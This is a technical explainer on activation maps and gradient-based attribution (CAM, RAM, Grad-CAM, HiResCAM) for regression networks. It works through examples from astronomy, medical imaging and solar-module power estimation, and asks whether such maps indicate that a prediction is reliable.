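# Activation maps for regression networks and what they say about the reliability of predictions

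## What an activation map of a regression network shows

An activation map is a heatmap drawn over a neural network's input to mark the parts that drive the output. Researchers developed these maps mainly for classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "soup bowl". Many networks in science and medicine are regression networks, which return a number instead, such as a patient's age or tomorrow's temperature. Their developers also draw activation maps, and often treat a map that highlights the expected region as a reason to trust the number.

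A typical case from astronomy is estimating the mass of a planet that cannot be seen. A planet forming in the disk of gas and dust around a young star can open a ring-shaped gap in the dust, and astronomers can estimate the planet's mass from the gap because its width and depth depend partly on that mass. Zhang, Zhu and Kang (2021), in *PGNets*, produced 6,240 images from 195 simulated disks and trained a network to estimate two numbers directly from each image, the planet's mass and the disk's viscosity, which reflects the turbulence of its gas. On test images, the mass estimates scattered around the true values by a factor of about 1.4 (one standard deviation).

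Zhang and colleagues then computed an activation map for a disk they had kept out of the training set. The map was brightest along the gap. They wrote that this "lends confidence to the network's reliability", because the older way of estimating masses also relies on the gap, but cautioned that not every test image gave so good a match. The true mass was 2.28 Jupiter masses. The network estimated 1.92 from the mapped image, which included simulated telescope effects, and 2.39 from an image of the same disk without those effects. Both are decent estimates, but a reader who saw only the bright gap could not tell which was closer, or whether either was close.

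### From an image to a number

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel; the disk images measured 64 by 64. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) gives the rule as

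$$Y^{(k)}_{i,j}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u}\sum_{v}F^{(k)}_{u,v}\,X_{i+u-1,\,j+v-1}+b^{(k)}\Big)$$

where $X$ is the image, $F^{(k)}$ holds the weights of filter number $k$, $b^{(k)}$ is the constant and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero and leaves positive ones alone. The resulting grid $Y^{(k)}$ is the filter's feature map.

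Suppose the brightness along a short line across the disk is 9, 9, 2, 9, 9, with the gap in the middle, and the filter has weights 1, −2, 1 and no constant. The sums are −7, 14 and −7. After the ReLU, the feature map is 0, 14, 0, which is high at the gap and zero elsewhere. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps, in this case to reduce the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the true values.

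*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses "activation map" for each filter's output, whereas most work on explanation reserves the term for the final heatmap.

Many networks shrink their feature maps by pooling, which keeps only the largest value or the average of each small window, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) describes. The final layers turn the small feature maps that remain into the output number. An activation map is a weighted sum of the feature maps from a late layer, enlarged to the size of the image. Each feature map's weight reflects its importance to the output. Zhang and colleagues used a version called Grad-CAM, which computes the weights from gradients.

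The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when that pixel changes slightly and all others stay fixed. If raising one pixel by 0.01 raises the predicted mass by 0.002 Jupiter masses, the gradient there is 0.2. A procedure called backpropagation calculates the gradients for all pixels in a single backward pass through the network, so it takes little computation.

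### Sensitivity and contribution

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned gradients into a picture by plotting their size at each pixel. The result is the saliency map:

$$M_i=\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

They took $f$ to be a class score. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* treats regression as the case with only one output, so $f$ can also be a predicted mass.

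A saliency map shows sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Readers often want to know instead how much each input contributed to a particular output. In a linear model $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the sensitivities are $w_1$ and $w_2$, whatever the inputs are, while the contributions are $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$. Both measures are valid, but they can rank the inputs differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments that produce a total capital of $y=1.05x_1+10x_2$ after ten years. An extra dollar adds 10 dollars to the final capital in the second investment and only 1.05 in the first. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 dollars and the second only 10,000.

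Sensitivity and contribution also have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out. For the disk images, sensitivity is measured in Jupiter masses per unit of pixel brightness, and contribution in Jupiter masses.

Gradient times input extends the linear recipe to any network:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) presents the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Zero is therefore an implicit reference, and it may be an odd one. Zhang and colleagues reversed the brightness of their images, so that the gap had high values and the brightest pixels of the ring had the value 0. Gradient times input must give those ring pixels a score of exactly zero, however strongly the output responds to them. Without the reversal, the darkest pixels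 would have the zeros instead. The reversal could therefore change this kind of map completely, even though it had little effect on the network's results.

Integrated gradients make the reference explicit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, and average the gradient along the straight line from it to the actual input $x$:

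$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The inputs' scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference between the prediction and the reference value. Averaging also fixes a flaw of the plain gradient. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the input has raised the output. Integrated gradients from a reference of 0 give the input a score of 1.

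The drawback is that the attribution depends on the reference. For $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that integrated gradients credit each input with ½ when the reference is (0, 0). When the reference is (1, 0), they credit the first input with 0 and the second with 1.

These differences are also large in trained regression networks. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simple chaotic flow. Across 500 states of the system, the network's gradients were almost uncorrelated with the scores from gradient times input and closely related methods (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02, with signs kept).

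A Grad-CAM-style activation map doesn't fit neatly into either of the two ideas. *Saliency Maps* groups it with methods that use only the gradient. But it multiplies sensitivities by the values of the feature maps, so it looks more like gradient times input, computed on a late layer instead of on the pixels.

### Noise in the input, speckle in the map

The signal is the part of the input that depends on the quantity to be predicted, and input noise is variation that does not depend on it. If a network predicts the planet's mass, telescope interference is noise, and so is the tilt of the disk, because tilt is unrelated to the mass. Tilt would be signal for a network that estimates it.

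The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the strength of the two. If a pixel's value is $x=s+n$, with signal $s$ and independent noise $n$, a common definition is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(n)}$$

An SNR of ¼ means the noise has four times the variance of the signal and about twice its typical size. Other authors would give the SNR of the same input as ½, the ratio of typical sizes, or as −6 decibels, so figures from different studies may not be directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues added 10% noise to their images because it helped the training. If that percentage refers to the typical size of the signal, the SNR was 100, far above the range where noise outweighs signal.

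The ratio also depends on whether it is measured for one pixel or for the whole input. If 100 pixels carry the same faint signal with independent noise, and each has an SNR of ¼, their average has an SNR of 25. A network can therefore predict well from an image that looks like static to a person, even though each pixel carries little information.

Saliency maps often look grainy even when the input image is clean. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) collects three hypotheses about this. The grain may accurately reflect what the network does, it may come from meaningless local jumps in the gradient, or important inputs may fail to show up because the function has levelled off there, as in the example above. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the grain comes from the model or the method.

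Activation maps are mostly free of speckle because enlarging a coarse grid produces smooth blobs whatever the input looked like. A smooth map therefore does not show that the input was clean. SmoothGrad, the popular remedy for speckle, even makes maps smoother by adding different random noise to many copies of the image and averaging the resulting maps.

### From a map to trust in a prediction

The reasoning that leads from a bright gap to a trustworthy mass has three steps:

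1. The map shows what the model uses.
2. What the model uses is the signal.
3. A model that uses the signal is accurate on this input.

A map that meets the first condition is faithful, whether or not the model is right. A model that meets the second condition uses sound evidence. The conclusion is about whether the prediction is reliable, meaning that its error on this particular input is likely to be small.

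Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people. A map that highlights the gap is plausible. To test whether it is faithful, researchers have to alter the model or the input, for instance by deleting the highlighted pixels and checking whether the output changes, or build a model whose workings they already know. The results of such tests are hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a faulty model from a faulty map, or either of them from side effects of altering the data. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a network correctly answered "greyhound" for a photograph of a dog next to a book, but Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. The network may have relied on the book, or the map may have been wrong, and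 inspecting the picture can't determine which.

A faithful activation map cannot show whether the model uses sound evidence, because that depends on the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that neither checking predictions against outcomes nor checking an explanation against the model shows that the model works as the phenomenon does. That knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory, experiments or simulations with a known signal. Zhang and colleagues had it for their simulated disks because they had put the planets there. They had less of it for real disks, and they noted that some gaps very likely have causes other than planets. A map could faithfully highlight such a gap even if the gap held no information about any planet. A map also shows where the evidence is but not which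 feature of it the network uses. If a gap is bright on the map, the network may be responding to the gap's width, depth or lopsidedness, and these may not be equally good guides to the planet's mass.

The planet study gives two reasons why a network that relies on sound evidence may still predict inaccurately. A light planet in a disk of low viscosity can open a gap as wide as that of a heavy planet in a more viscous disk, and the network's errors reflected this ambiguity, since it tended to overestimate or underestimate mass and viscosity together. The training data also stopped at 3 Jupiter masses, so for a planet of 6 Jupiter masses, the network could attend to the right gap and still predict a mass far too low.

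Only comparing maps with actual errors, input by input, can test this last step directly. *VisFIS* (2022) offers some support for the step, though not from regression. Across 4 million test predictions by models that answer questions about pictures, answers tended to be more accurate when faithful explanations agreed better with human ones. For unfaithful explanations, agreement with human ones had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

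Higgs and colleagues found contrary evidence in a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system. Because the system's equations are known, they could calculate its true sensitivities and compare them with the network's. The two matched best in regions where the system responds much more strongly to some changes than to others, and forecast errors tended to be somewhat larger there, though the tendency was weak (rank correlation 0.23). In the calm regions, the network forecast well even though its sensitivities were often wrong, because small errors hardly grow there and many wrong models would do about as well. The network had three inputs and no image, so the result does not carry over directly to heatmaps, but it shows that a regression network's predictions can be most accurate in regions where its sensitivities match the true ones least.

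## How activation maps are computed for a numerical output

Most activation maps are based on class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Their method works for classifiers in which global average pooling reduces each feature map from the last convolutional layer to its average over all positions, and a final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those averages.

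Let $g_k(i,j)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and let $w_k^c$ be the weight that links this feature map to class $c$. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum instead of an average, which only changes the scale of the weights. The class score is then

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\sum_{i,j}g_k(i,j)=\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c\,g_k(i,j)\Big)$$

Both sides contain the same terms in a different order. The right-hand side has one bracket for each position, and the grid of these brackets is the class activation map. A position raised the class score if its value is positive and lowered it if its value is negative.

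The map is a coarse grid, so Zhou and colleagues enlarged it to the size of the image. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, ends in 7 by 7 feature maps, and the researchers removed some of its late layers to get 14 by 14 maps, which located objects better. The modified network was trained without object positions and had an error rate of 37.1% at naming and locating objects in photographs, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with them.

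### Regression activation maps

Zhou and colleagues remarked that the same technique applies to regression. Wang and Yang (2017), in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection via Deep Convolutional Networks for Discriminative Localization*, put this into practice and named the result the regression activation map (RAM). Their network has a single output $\hat y$, so the index for the class disappears:

$$G(i,j)=\sum_k w_k\,g_k(i,j),\qquad \hat y=\sum_{i,j}G(i,j)$$

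The map divides the prediction among the positions, so each value is the amount its position contributes. In a network that estimates age in years, a cell with the value 3 adds three years to the estimate.

A small example has two feature maps. The first responds to something in the top left corner and has a weight of 1, and the second responds to something in the bottom right corner and has a weight of −0.5:

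$$g_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad g_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Sum pooling turns each feature map into the number 4, so the output is $1\times4-0.5\times4=2$. The RAM is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

and its entries add up to 2. The two corners are equally active in the feature maps, but one raised the prediction and the other lowered it.

Most networks also add a constant $b$ in the final layer, so the entries add up to $\hat y-b$. Zhou and colleagues set this constant to zero because it made little difference to classification, and Wang and Yang's formula omits it. The constant can matter more in regression. If a network estimates ages around 50 and its constant is 45, the map accounts for only the remaining five years or so.

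### The retina study

Wang and Yang developed the RAM for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which long-standing diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels. They used 35,126 retina photographs from a public competition on the website Kaggle. Clinicians had graded each photograph from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the proliferative stage, in which fragile new vessels grow). The networks learned to predict the grade as a continuous number, which Wang and Yang then rounded to the nearest grade.

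They measured agreement with the clinicians by the quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Their system scored 0.850 on the public part of the competition's test set and 0.841 on the private part. The benchmark, which had come second in the competition, scored 0.854 and 0.845. Replacing large fully connected layers with pooling therefore reduced accuracy very little and cut the number of parameters by about a fifth.

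However, the maps did not come from the system that achieved this score, which was an ensemble. Wang and Yang blended pooled features from many differently altered copies of the images, fed them into a further fully connected network, and averaged six such blends. The formula for $G$ does not apply to the ensemble because its output is not a single weighted sum of pooled feature maps.

To compute the maps, the researchers used one of their two network designs with small input images of 128 and 256 pixels. They removed several late layers, which gave feature maps of 54 by 54 and 56 by 56, and fine-tuned the shortened networks on the training data. They reported no kappa for these networks. Without blending, the full-length designs had kappas of about 0.70 on validation images of 256 pixels and about 0.80 at 512 pixels, so the shortened networks probably scored well below the headline figure.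 For one example image, they gave values of 5.06 and 4.63, which are apparently severity estimates and are both above the scale's maximum of 4.

Wang and Yang judged the maps by eye. They averaged the maps from the two image sizes, placed the result beside the photograph for a few examples, and interpreted the bright areas in terms of the disease. In one severe case, they found the map concentrated on the border where balloon-like bulges in the vessels occur. They did not compare the maps with lesions outlined by a clinician or count how often the maps matched the expected pathology. The examples show that the maps can look plausible, but do not establish that they reflect what the network used to make its predictions.

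Wang and Yang also showed some failures. The networks often underestimated the severity, and in one such case the map did not highlight abnormal growth in the top left corner of the retina. The map helped to explain this error, but they knew the prediction was wrong because they had the clinician's grade.

### Grad-CAM with a numerical output

A RAM requires pooling followed by a single linear unit, meaning a unit that computes a weighted sum plus a constant. The method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) removes this restriction and needs no change to the network and no retraining. For a network with one numerical output, it works as follows:

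1. Run the input through the network and store the feature maps $g_k$ of a late convolutional layer.
2. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the prediction $\hat y$ with respect to every entry of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients over all $Z$ positions of each feature map. The average $\alpha_k$ is the weight of that feature map.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
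5. Replace negative values by zero with a ReLU, a step that some developers change or leave out.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the input and, usually, rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to

$$L(i,j)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k\,g_k(i,j)\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial g_k(i,j)}$$

The only change from classification is that $\hat y$ replaces the class score in step 2. In MATLAB's *gradCAM* function, the user supplies a rule that reduces the network's output to a single number. For a network with one output, the rule just returns that output. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025) similarly adapted LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, to predicting age from brain scans by omitting the step that turns a score into a class label.

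Rescaling in step 6 removes the units. Patients with predicted grades of 1 and 4 can have maps with identical colours, because the brightest point is scaled to 1 in both. The map shows which regions mattered most relative to each other, but not how much of the prediction each region accounts for.

Grad-CAM explains one number at a time, so using it on a network with several outputs also requires choosing which output to explain. *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes a network that predicts a sequence of future states for a vehicle on rough terrain. The network's developers computed the map only for the x position in the first predicted state because, in their view, the maps for other quantities and later moments looked similar.

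*Interpretable inverse design of optical multilayer thin films* (2025) combines all the outputs instead of choosing one. Its network predicts many optical properties of a stack of thin films. A RAM-like table has one row for each position in the stack and one column for each property, and the average of each column is the predicted value. Averaging the absolute values in each row gives an importance score for that position. These scores don't add up to any prediction, and a position that raises one property and lowers another by the same amount scores as high as one that raises both by that amount.

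### When Grad-CAM and RAM are the same map

For networks that end in pooling and one linear unit, Grad-CAM reproduces the RAM up to a constant factor and the final ReLU. To see why, write the prediction as

$$\hat y=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac1P\sum_{i,j}g_k(i,j)$$

with $P=1$ for sum pooling and $P=Z$ for average pooling. Each entry of feature map $k$ appears in this formula exactly once, with the factor $w_k/P$, so

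$$\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial g_k(i,j)}=\frac{w_k}{P}$$

at every position. The average of identical numbers is the same number, which means that $\alpha_k=w_k/P$. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore

$$\sum_k\alpha_k\,g_k(i,j)=\frac1P\sum_k w_k\,g_k(i,j)=\frac{G(i,j)}{P}$$

The two maps are identical with sum pooling and differ by the factor $Z$ with average pooling, but rescaling the map removes this factor. *Visual Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Network Predictions in Classifying Medical Image Modalities* sums the gradients instead of averaging them, which removes the factor for average pooling and leaves the ReLU as the only difference.

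In the example with two corners, the gradients are 1 everywhere in the first feature map and −0.5 everywhere in the second. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same grid as the RAM, with 4 in the top left corner and −2 in the bottom right. The ReLU then sets the −2 to zero, so the entries of the finished map add up to 4, although the network predicted 2.

The map's pattern also stays the same if the network transforms the weighted sum at the end, for example by exponentiating it to turn the logarithm of a mass into a mass. By the chain rule, this multiplies all the gradients by the same positive number, so only the map's scale changes. However, the map's entries no longer add up to the prediction.

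*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves the equivalence for class scores and notes that several popular families of networks, including ResNet and DenseNet, have this final stage. For a standard ResNet with a single numerical output, a RAM and a Grad-CAM map of the last convolutional layer differ little apart from the treatment of negative values.

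### When the position of a feature matters

Global pooling treats all positions alike, which is a disadvantage if the target depends on where things are. In *Learning Photography Aesthetics with Deep CNNs*, Malu, Bapi and Indurkhya (2017) trained a network with global pooling to rate photographs and drew maps from its output weights. Its overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, but the correlation was only 0.18 for the "rule of thirds", which concerns where the main elements lie in the frame. Malu and colleagues suspected that pooling caused the low score, though they had also distorted the photographs to fit a square, and an earlier network without global pooling reached only 0.23.

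Many regression networks therefore skip the pooling and give every position its own weight. The regression example in the MathWorks documentation is a network that estimates the rotation angle of a handwritten digit. Its last 32 feature maps, each 7 by 7, feed directly into one linear unit, so each map has 49 weights. For a digit rotated by 29 degrees, the network predicts 26.6 degrees. The documentation then applies Grad-CAM, which replaces each map's 49 weights with their average.

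That average can be badly misleading. Suppose a network has a single feature map with two positions and the values $(5,3)$, and the linear unit has the weights $(1,-1)$. The network subtracts the right value from the left, so its output is $5-3=2$. The gradients are 1 and −1, which average to 0. Grad-CAM therefore multiplies the whole feature map by 0 and produces a blank map, even though both positions influenced the output.

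With the weights $(3,-1)$, the output is $15-3=12$ and the average gradient is 1. The Grad-CAM map is now $(5,3)$, which shows the second position as raising the prediction, although that position lowered it by 3.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each entry of a feature map by its own gradient and adds up the products over the feature maps:

$$H(i,j)=\sum_k\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial g_k(i,j)}\,g_k(i,j)$$

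In the first case this gives $(5,-3)$, which adds up to the output of 2, and in the second it gives $(15,-3)$, which adds up to 12.

This is no accident of the numbers. If the last convolutional layer feeds into one fully connected layer with a single output, then

$$\hat y=b+\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k(i,j)\,g_k(i,j)$$

The gradient at each entry is its weight $w_k(i,j)$, so HiResCAM consists of the terms that the network adds up. Draelos and Carin conclude that HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only locations that the network used if the network ends in one fully connected layer and the map comes from the last convolutional layer. Pooled networks are a special case in which all positions share a weight and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM coincide.

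The guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers or to maps of earlier layers. In these cases, the gradient varies with the input and can vanish where a later layer saturates. Gradient times input has the same weakness and is equivalent to HiResCAM applied to the pixels.

Two sets of experiments suggest that the averaging also makes Grad-CAM's maps inaccurate in large networks. Both used classifiers, but the argument concerns a single output score, so it also applies to regression. Draelos and Carin trained two networks that end in one fully connected layer without pooling, which guarantees that HiResCAM's maps are correct. Grad-CAM's maps differed from them for all 20 types of object. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as if a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, whereas HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

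Grad-CAM's maps nevertheless overlapped the outlines of the objects slightly better than HiResCAM's (31.8% against 29.1% in one of the two networks). Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also found Grad-CAM's more focused on the object for most types of object. A reader who chose the method whose maps better fit the expected region would therefore have chosen Grad-CAM, even though it is the less faithful of the two.

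Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use the bottom of the image. They set to zero all the weights connecting the lowest 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps to the rest of the network, and kept them at zero during training. The network's top five predictions still included the right label for 87.0% of images. Grad-CAM highlighted areas at the bottom anyway, because it gives each feature map a single weight for all positions, including those the network does not use.

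They also analyzed a small network with random weights and one linear layer, half of which they had disconnected. They proved that with more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the disconnected part of the image is not blank. The theorem is weaker than it may sound, since the random weights are as likely to produce negative values there as positive ones, and the expected value is positive only because the ReLU removes the negative ones. But the experiment shows that the problem persists after training.

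The same experiment shows a limit of HiResCAM. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had disconnected 64% of the rows in the feature maps, but only the bottom 24% of the image could no longer affect the network's output, because each cell of a late feature map draws on a large patch of the image. The five connected rows would cover the top 36% of an enlarged map, but the evidence in them could come from anywhere in the top 76% of the image. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells of the feature map, while enlarging the map assumes that each cell's evidence lies in the part of the image it covers, which may be far from true in deep networks.

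### Several methods named Grad-RAM

The name "Grad-RAM" (gradient-weighted regression activation mapping) refers to at least two different calculations. Monteiro, Simões and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable deep drug–target representations for binding affinity prediction*, use it for ordinary Grad-CAM with the predicted number in place of the class score. Their network estimates how strongly a drug binds to a protein, and the map covers the character sequences that describe the drug and the protein. *A multicohort geometric deep learning study* applies the same formula to predicting intelligence scores from brain anatomy but keeps the name Grad-CAM.

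Monteiro and colleagues also tried two modifications. One weights each feature map by its largest gradient instead of its average gradient. The other, which they call guided gradients, first sets a gradient to zero unless both it and the feature value are positive.

These options differ less than they seem to because the network uses global max pooling. It passes on only the largest value in each feature map, so the gradient is zero at all other positions. If the remaining gradient is positive, the maximum and the average over the map differ only by the factor $Z$, with or without the guided step. If it is negative, the maximum and the guided step both give zero, and only the plain average keeps it. This fits the comparison with known binding sites, where three of the four combinations had identical scores and the plain average scored slightly lower.

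Max pooling also breaks the equivalence with RAM. For the earlier feature map $(5,3)$, with max pooling and a weight of 1, the output is 5 and the gradients are $(1,0)$. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to ½ and gives $(2.5,1.5)$, which highlights a position that the pooling discarded. HiResCAM gives $(5,0)$.

Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble manifold based regularized multi-modal graph convolutional network for cognitive ability prediction*, use the name Grad-RAM for something else. Their network predicts scores on a test of reading, spelling and mathematics from brain activity in 264 regions. For region $q$, the method computes

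$$a_q=\frac{1}{NC}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\partial\hat y_n}{\partial z_{n,q,c}}\,z_{n,q,c}\Big)$$

where $z_{n,q,c}$ is feature $c$ of that region in person $n$. Each feature keeps its own gradient, as in HiResCAM, but the sum runs over all the people as well as the features. The result is one map for the whole group. A region that raised the predicted score by 3 points in half of the people and lowered it by 3 in the other half would receive a value of zero. Such a map may help to identify regions related to ability across a population, but it contains no information about whether the prediction for a particular person is reliable.

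### Maps that are part of the prediction

All of these methods are applied after training. Hoffmann, Buerhop-Lutz and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning-based Pipeline for Module Power Prediction from EL Measurements*, instead built the map into the network. They wanted to estimate the power of damaged solar modules from electroluminescence images, in which a current makes the working parts of the module glow while disconnected parts stay dark. Their dataset had 719 images of 137 modules, each with a measurement of the whole module's power.

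The network first combines its 512 last feature maps into a single map $f$ by a weighted sum at each position, which is the same operation as in a RAM. It then computes the module's power as a fraction of the rating on its data sheet:

$$\hat y=1-\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(i,j)\big)$$

The 1 stands for a module that delivers its full rated power. Since the ReLU is never negative, each position can only reduce the prediction or leave it unchanged, so the map can be read directly as lost power. If the module is rated at 240 watts and the values within one solar cell add up to 0.02, that cell accounts for 4.8 watts of the predicted loss.

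The solar network computes its prediction from the map, so there is no separate explanation that could disagree with the model. Applying a ReLU to a finished Grad-CAM map hides negative values that still affected the output, as in the example where the map added up to 4 and the prediction was 2. In the solar network, the ReLU removes those values from the prediction too. Regions also can't cancel each other, and the starting value of 1 has a physical meaning, unlike the arbitrary constant $b$ of most networks.

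After training, the maps contained a small constant value even for intact modules. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this value from modules near full power and subtracted it from all maps, so the corrected losses no longer add up exactly to the predicted total.

The maps mostly highlighted fractures, which disconnect part of a cell, rather than cracks, which leave it connected. The power loss in each cell was roughly proportional to its dark area. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this pattern without the network by predicting each module's power from its total dark area alone. The average error was 8.5 watts, compared with 7.3 watts for a network of the same type without the constraint. The maps suggested the hypothesis that dark area carries most of the signal in this dataset, and this separate test is good evidence for it.

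The losses of individual cells are less certain. The training data contained only the total loss for each module, which can be divided among the cells in many ways. The cells are also connected in series, so the weakest one can limit the others, and adding up independent losses only approximates the physics.

In *Module-Power Prediction from PL Measurements using Deep Learning*, Hoffmann, Hepp and colleagues (2021) partly checked how the maps divide power loss among cells. They applied the method to 54 photoluminescence images. These are easier to take than electroluminescence images because a light source replaces the current, but disconnected areas do not always look dark in them. The average error was 11.7 watts, against 26.0 watts for a baseline that always predicted the training average. In the one module whose map they published, two damaged cells looked similar in the photoluminescence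 image, but the map assigned a larger loss to one of them. An electroluminescence image of the same module confirmed that this cell had more damage.

Building the map into the network does not make its predictions accurate on unfamiliar inputs. When the ordinary network in the 2020 study was trained on one type of module and tested on two others, its average error rose from 3.2% to 9.5% of rated power. A constrained network's map would still add up exactly to its prediction for the unfamiliar modules, however wrong that prediction was.

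## How sign, reference value and layer change the map

By design, every value in the solar network's map is lost power, measured from the module's full rating. Most regression networks have no such convention, so a developer who applies Grad-CAM to one has to decide what to do with negative values, which number to compare the prediction with, and which layer to use. In classification, the first two choices have natural answers, because the developer wants to know which regions support a class and can compare the score with the one at which the decision flips. A regression output, such as a predicted age of 42, has no opposing class and no such threshold.

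### Positive, absolute and signed maps

Grad-CAM's ReLU removes regions that lower the output. In *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex in Healthy Adult* (2021), Yang, Pan and colleagues consider this reasonable for a classifier but not for regression, where features that lower the predicted value also affect the result. They trained a network to estimate age from chest X-rays of healthy adults, with an average error of 2.1 years. In their maps they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, while other developers keep the signs.

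The earlier example with two corners, in which the network predicted 2, gives three different maps:

| Treatment | Top row; bottom row | Sum | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4, 0; 0, 0 | 4 | Only the top left corner matters |
| Absolute value | 4, 0; 0, 2 | 6 | Both corners matter, the top left twice as much, but the direction is unknown |
| Signed | 4, 0; 0, −2 | 2 | The top left raised the prediction, and the bottom right lowered it by half as much |

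The ReLU map also depends on the direction of the output scale. If a developer reverses the sign of a severity score to report health instead, the network's computation is otherwise the same, but every value in the map changes sign, so the ReLU now leaves only the bottom right corner. The absolute map stays the same, and the signed map swaps its colours.

Signed maps need a colour scale with zero in the middle. The usual rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 would turn values of 4, 0 and −2 into 1, ⅓ and 0. The corner that lowered the prediction would then look less important than the two corners that had no effect on it.

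Yang and colleagues aligned the X-rays, averaged the absolute maps within five-year age groups, and compared the groups. From about age 40, the averages highlighted the aortic arch and the heart. The researchers linked this to the aorta widening and calcifying with age. This explanation is plausible, but the absolute map would look the same if the network had treated a narrow aortic arch as a sign of youth.

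The strength of the highlighting is also hard to compare between ages. The network's last step is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps the predicted age between 12 and 102. All the gradients are multiplied by the sigmoid's slope, which is 2.8 times as steep at a predicted age of 57 as at 21. Unless the researchers took the gradients before this step or rescaled each person's map, the slope alone would make maps stronger for people in their fifties than for people in their twenties.

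### Why 42 and not 40

Someone who asks why a network estimated an age of 42 usually has another number in mind, such as the person's actual age. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that this reference value is part of the question, and that the user should state it in the target's units. One of their examples is an item valued at 1,200 dollars that usually costs 1,000. The explanation should account for the extra 200 dollars, and its scores should be in dollars.

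The obvious way to include a reference value $\tilde y$ is to explain the difference $\hat y-\tilde y$. However, subtracting a constant does not change the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial(\hat y-\tilde y)}{\partial g_k(i,j)}=\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial g_k(i,j)}$$

The Grad-CAM map is therefore also the same for "why 42 and not 40", "why 42 and not 0" and "why 42 and not 80", even though the last question is about what makes the person look young. A RAM has the same limitation because subtracting 40 changes only the constant $b$, which the map leaves out.

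Letzgus and colleagues use an auction to show how much the reference value can matter. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. Relative to a price of 0, both bidders deserve roughly half the credit. But if the seller would not accept less than 1,000, only the first bidder contributed to the 100 above that minimum.

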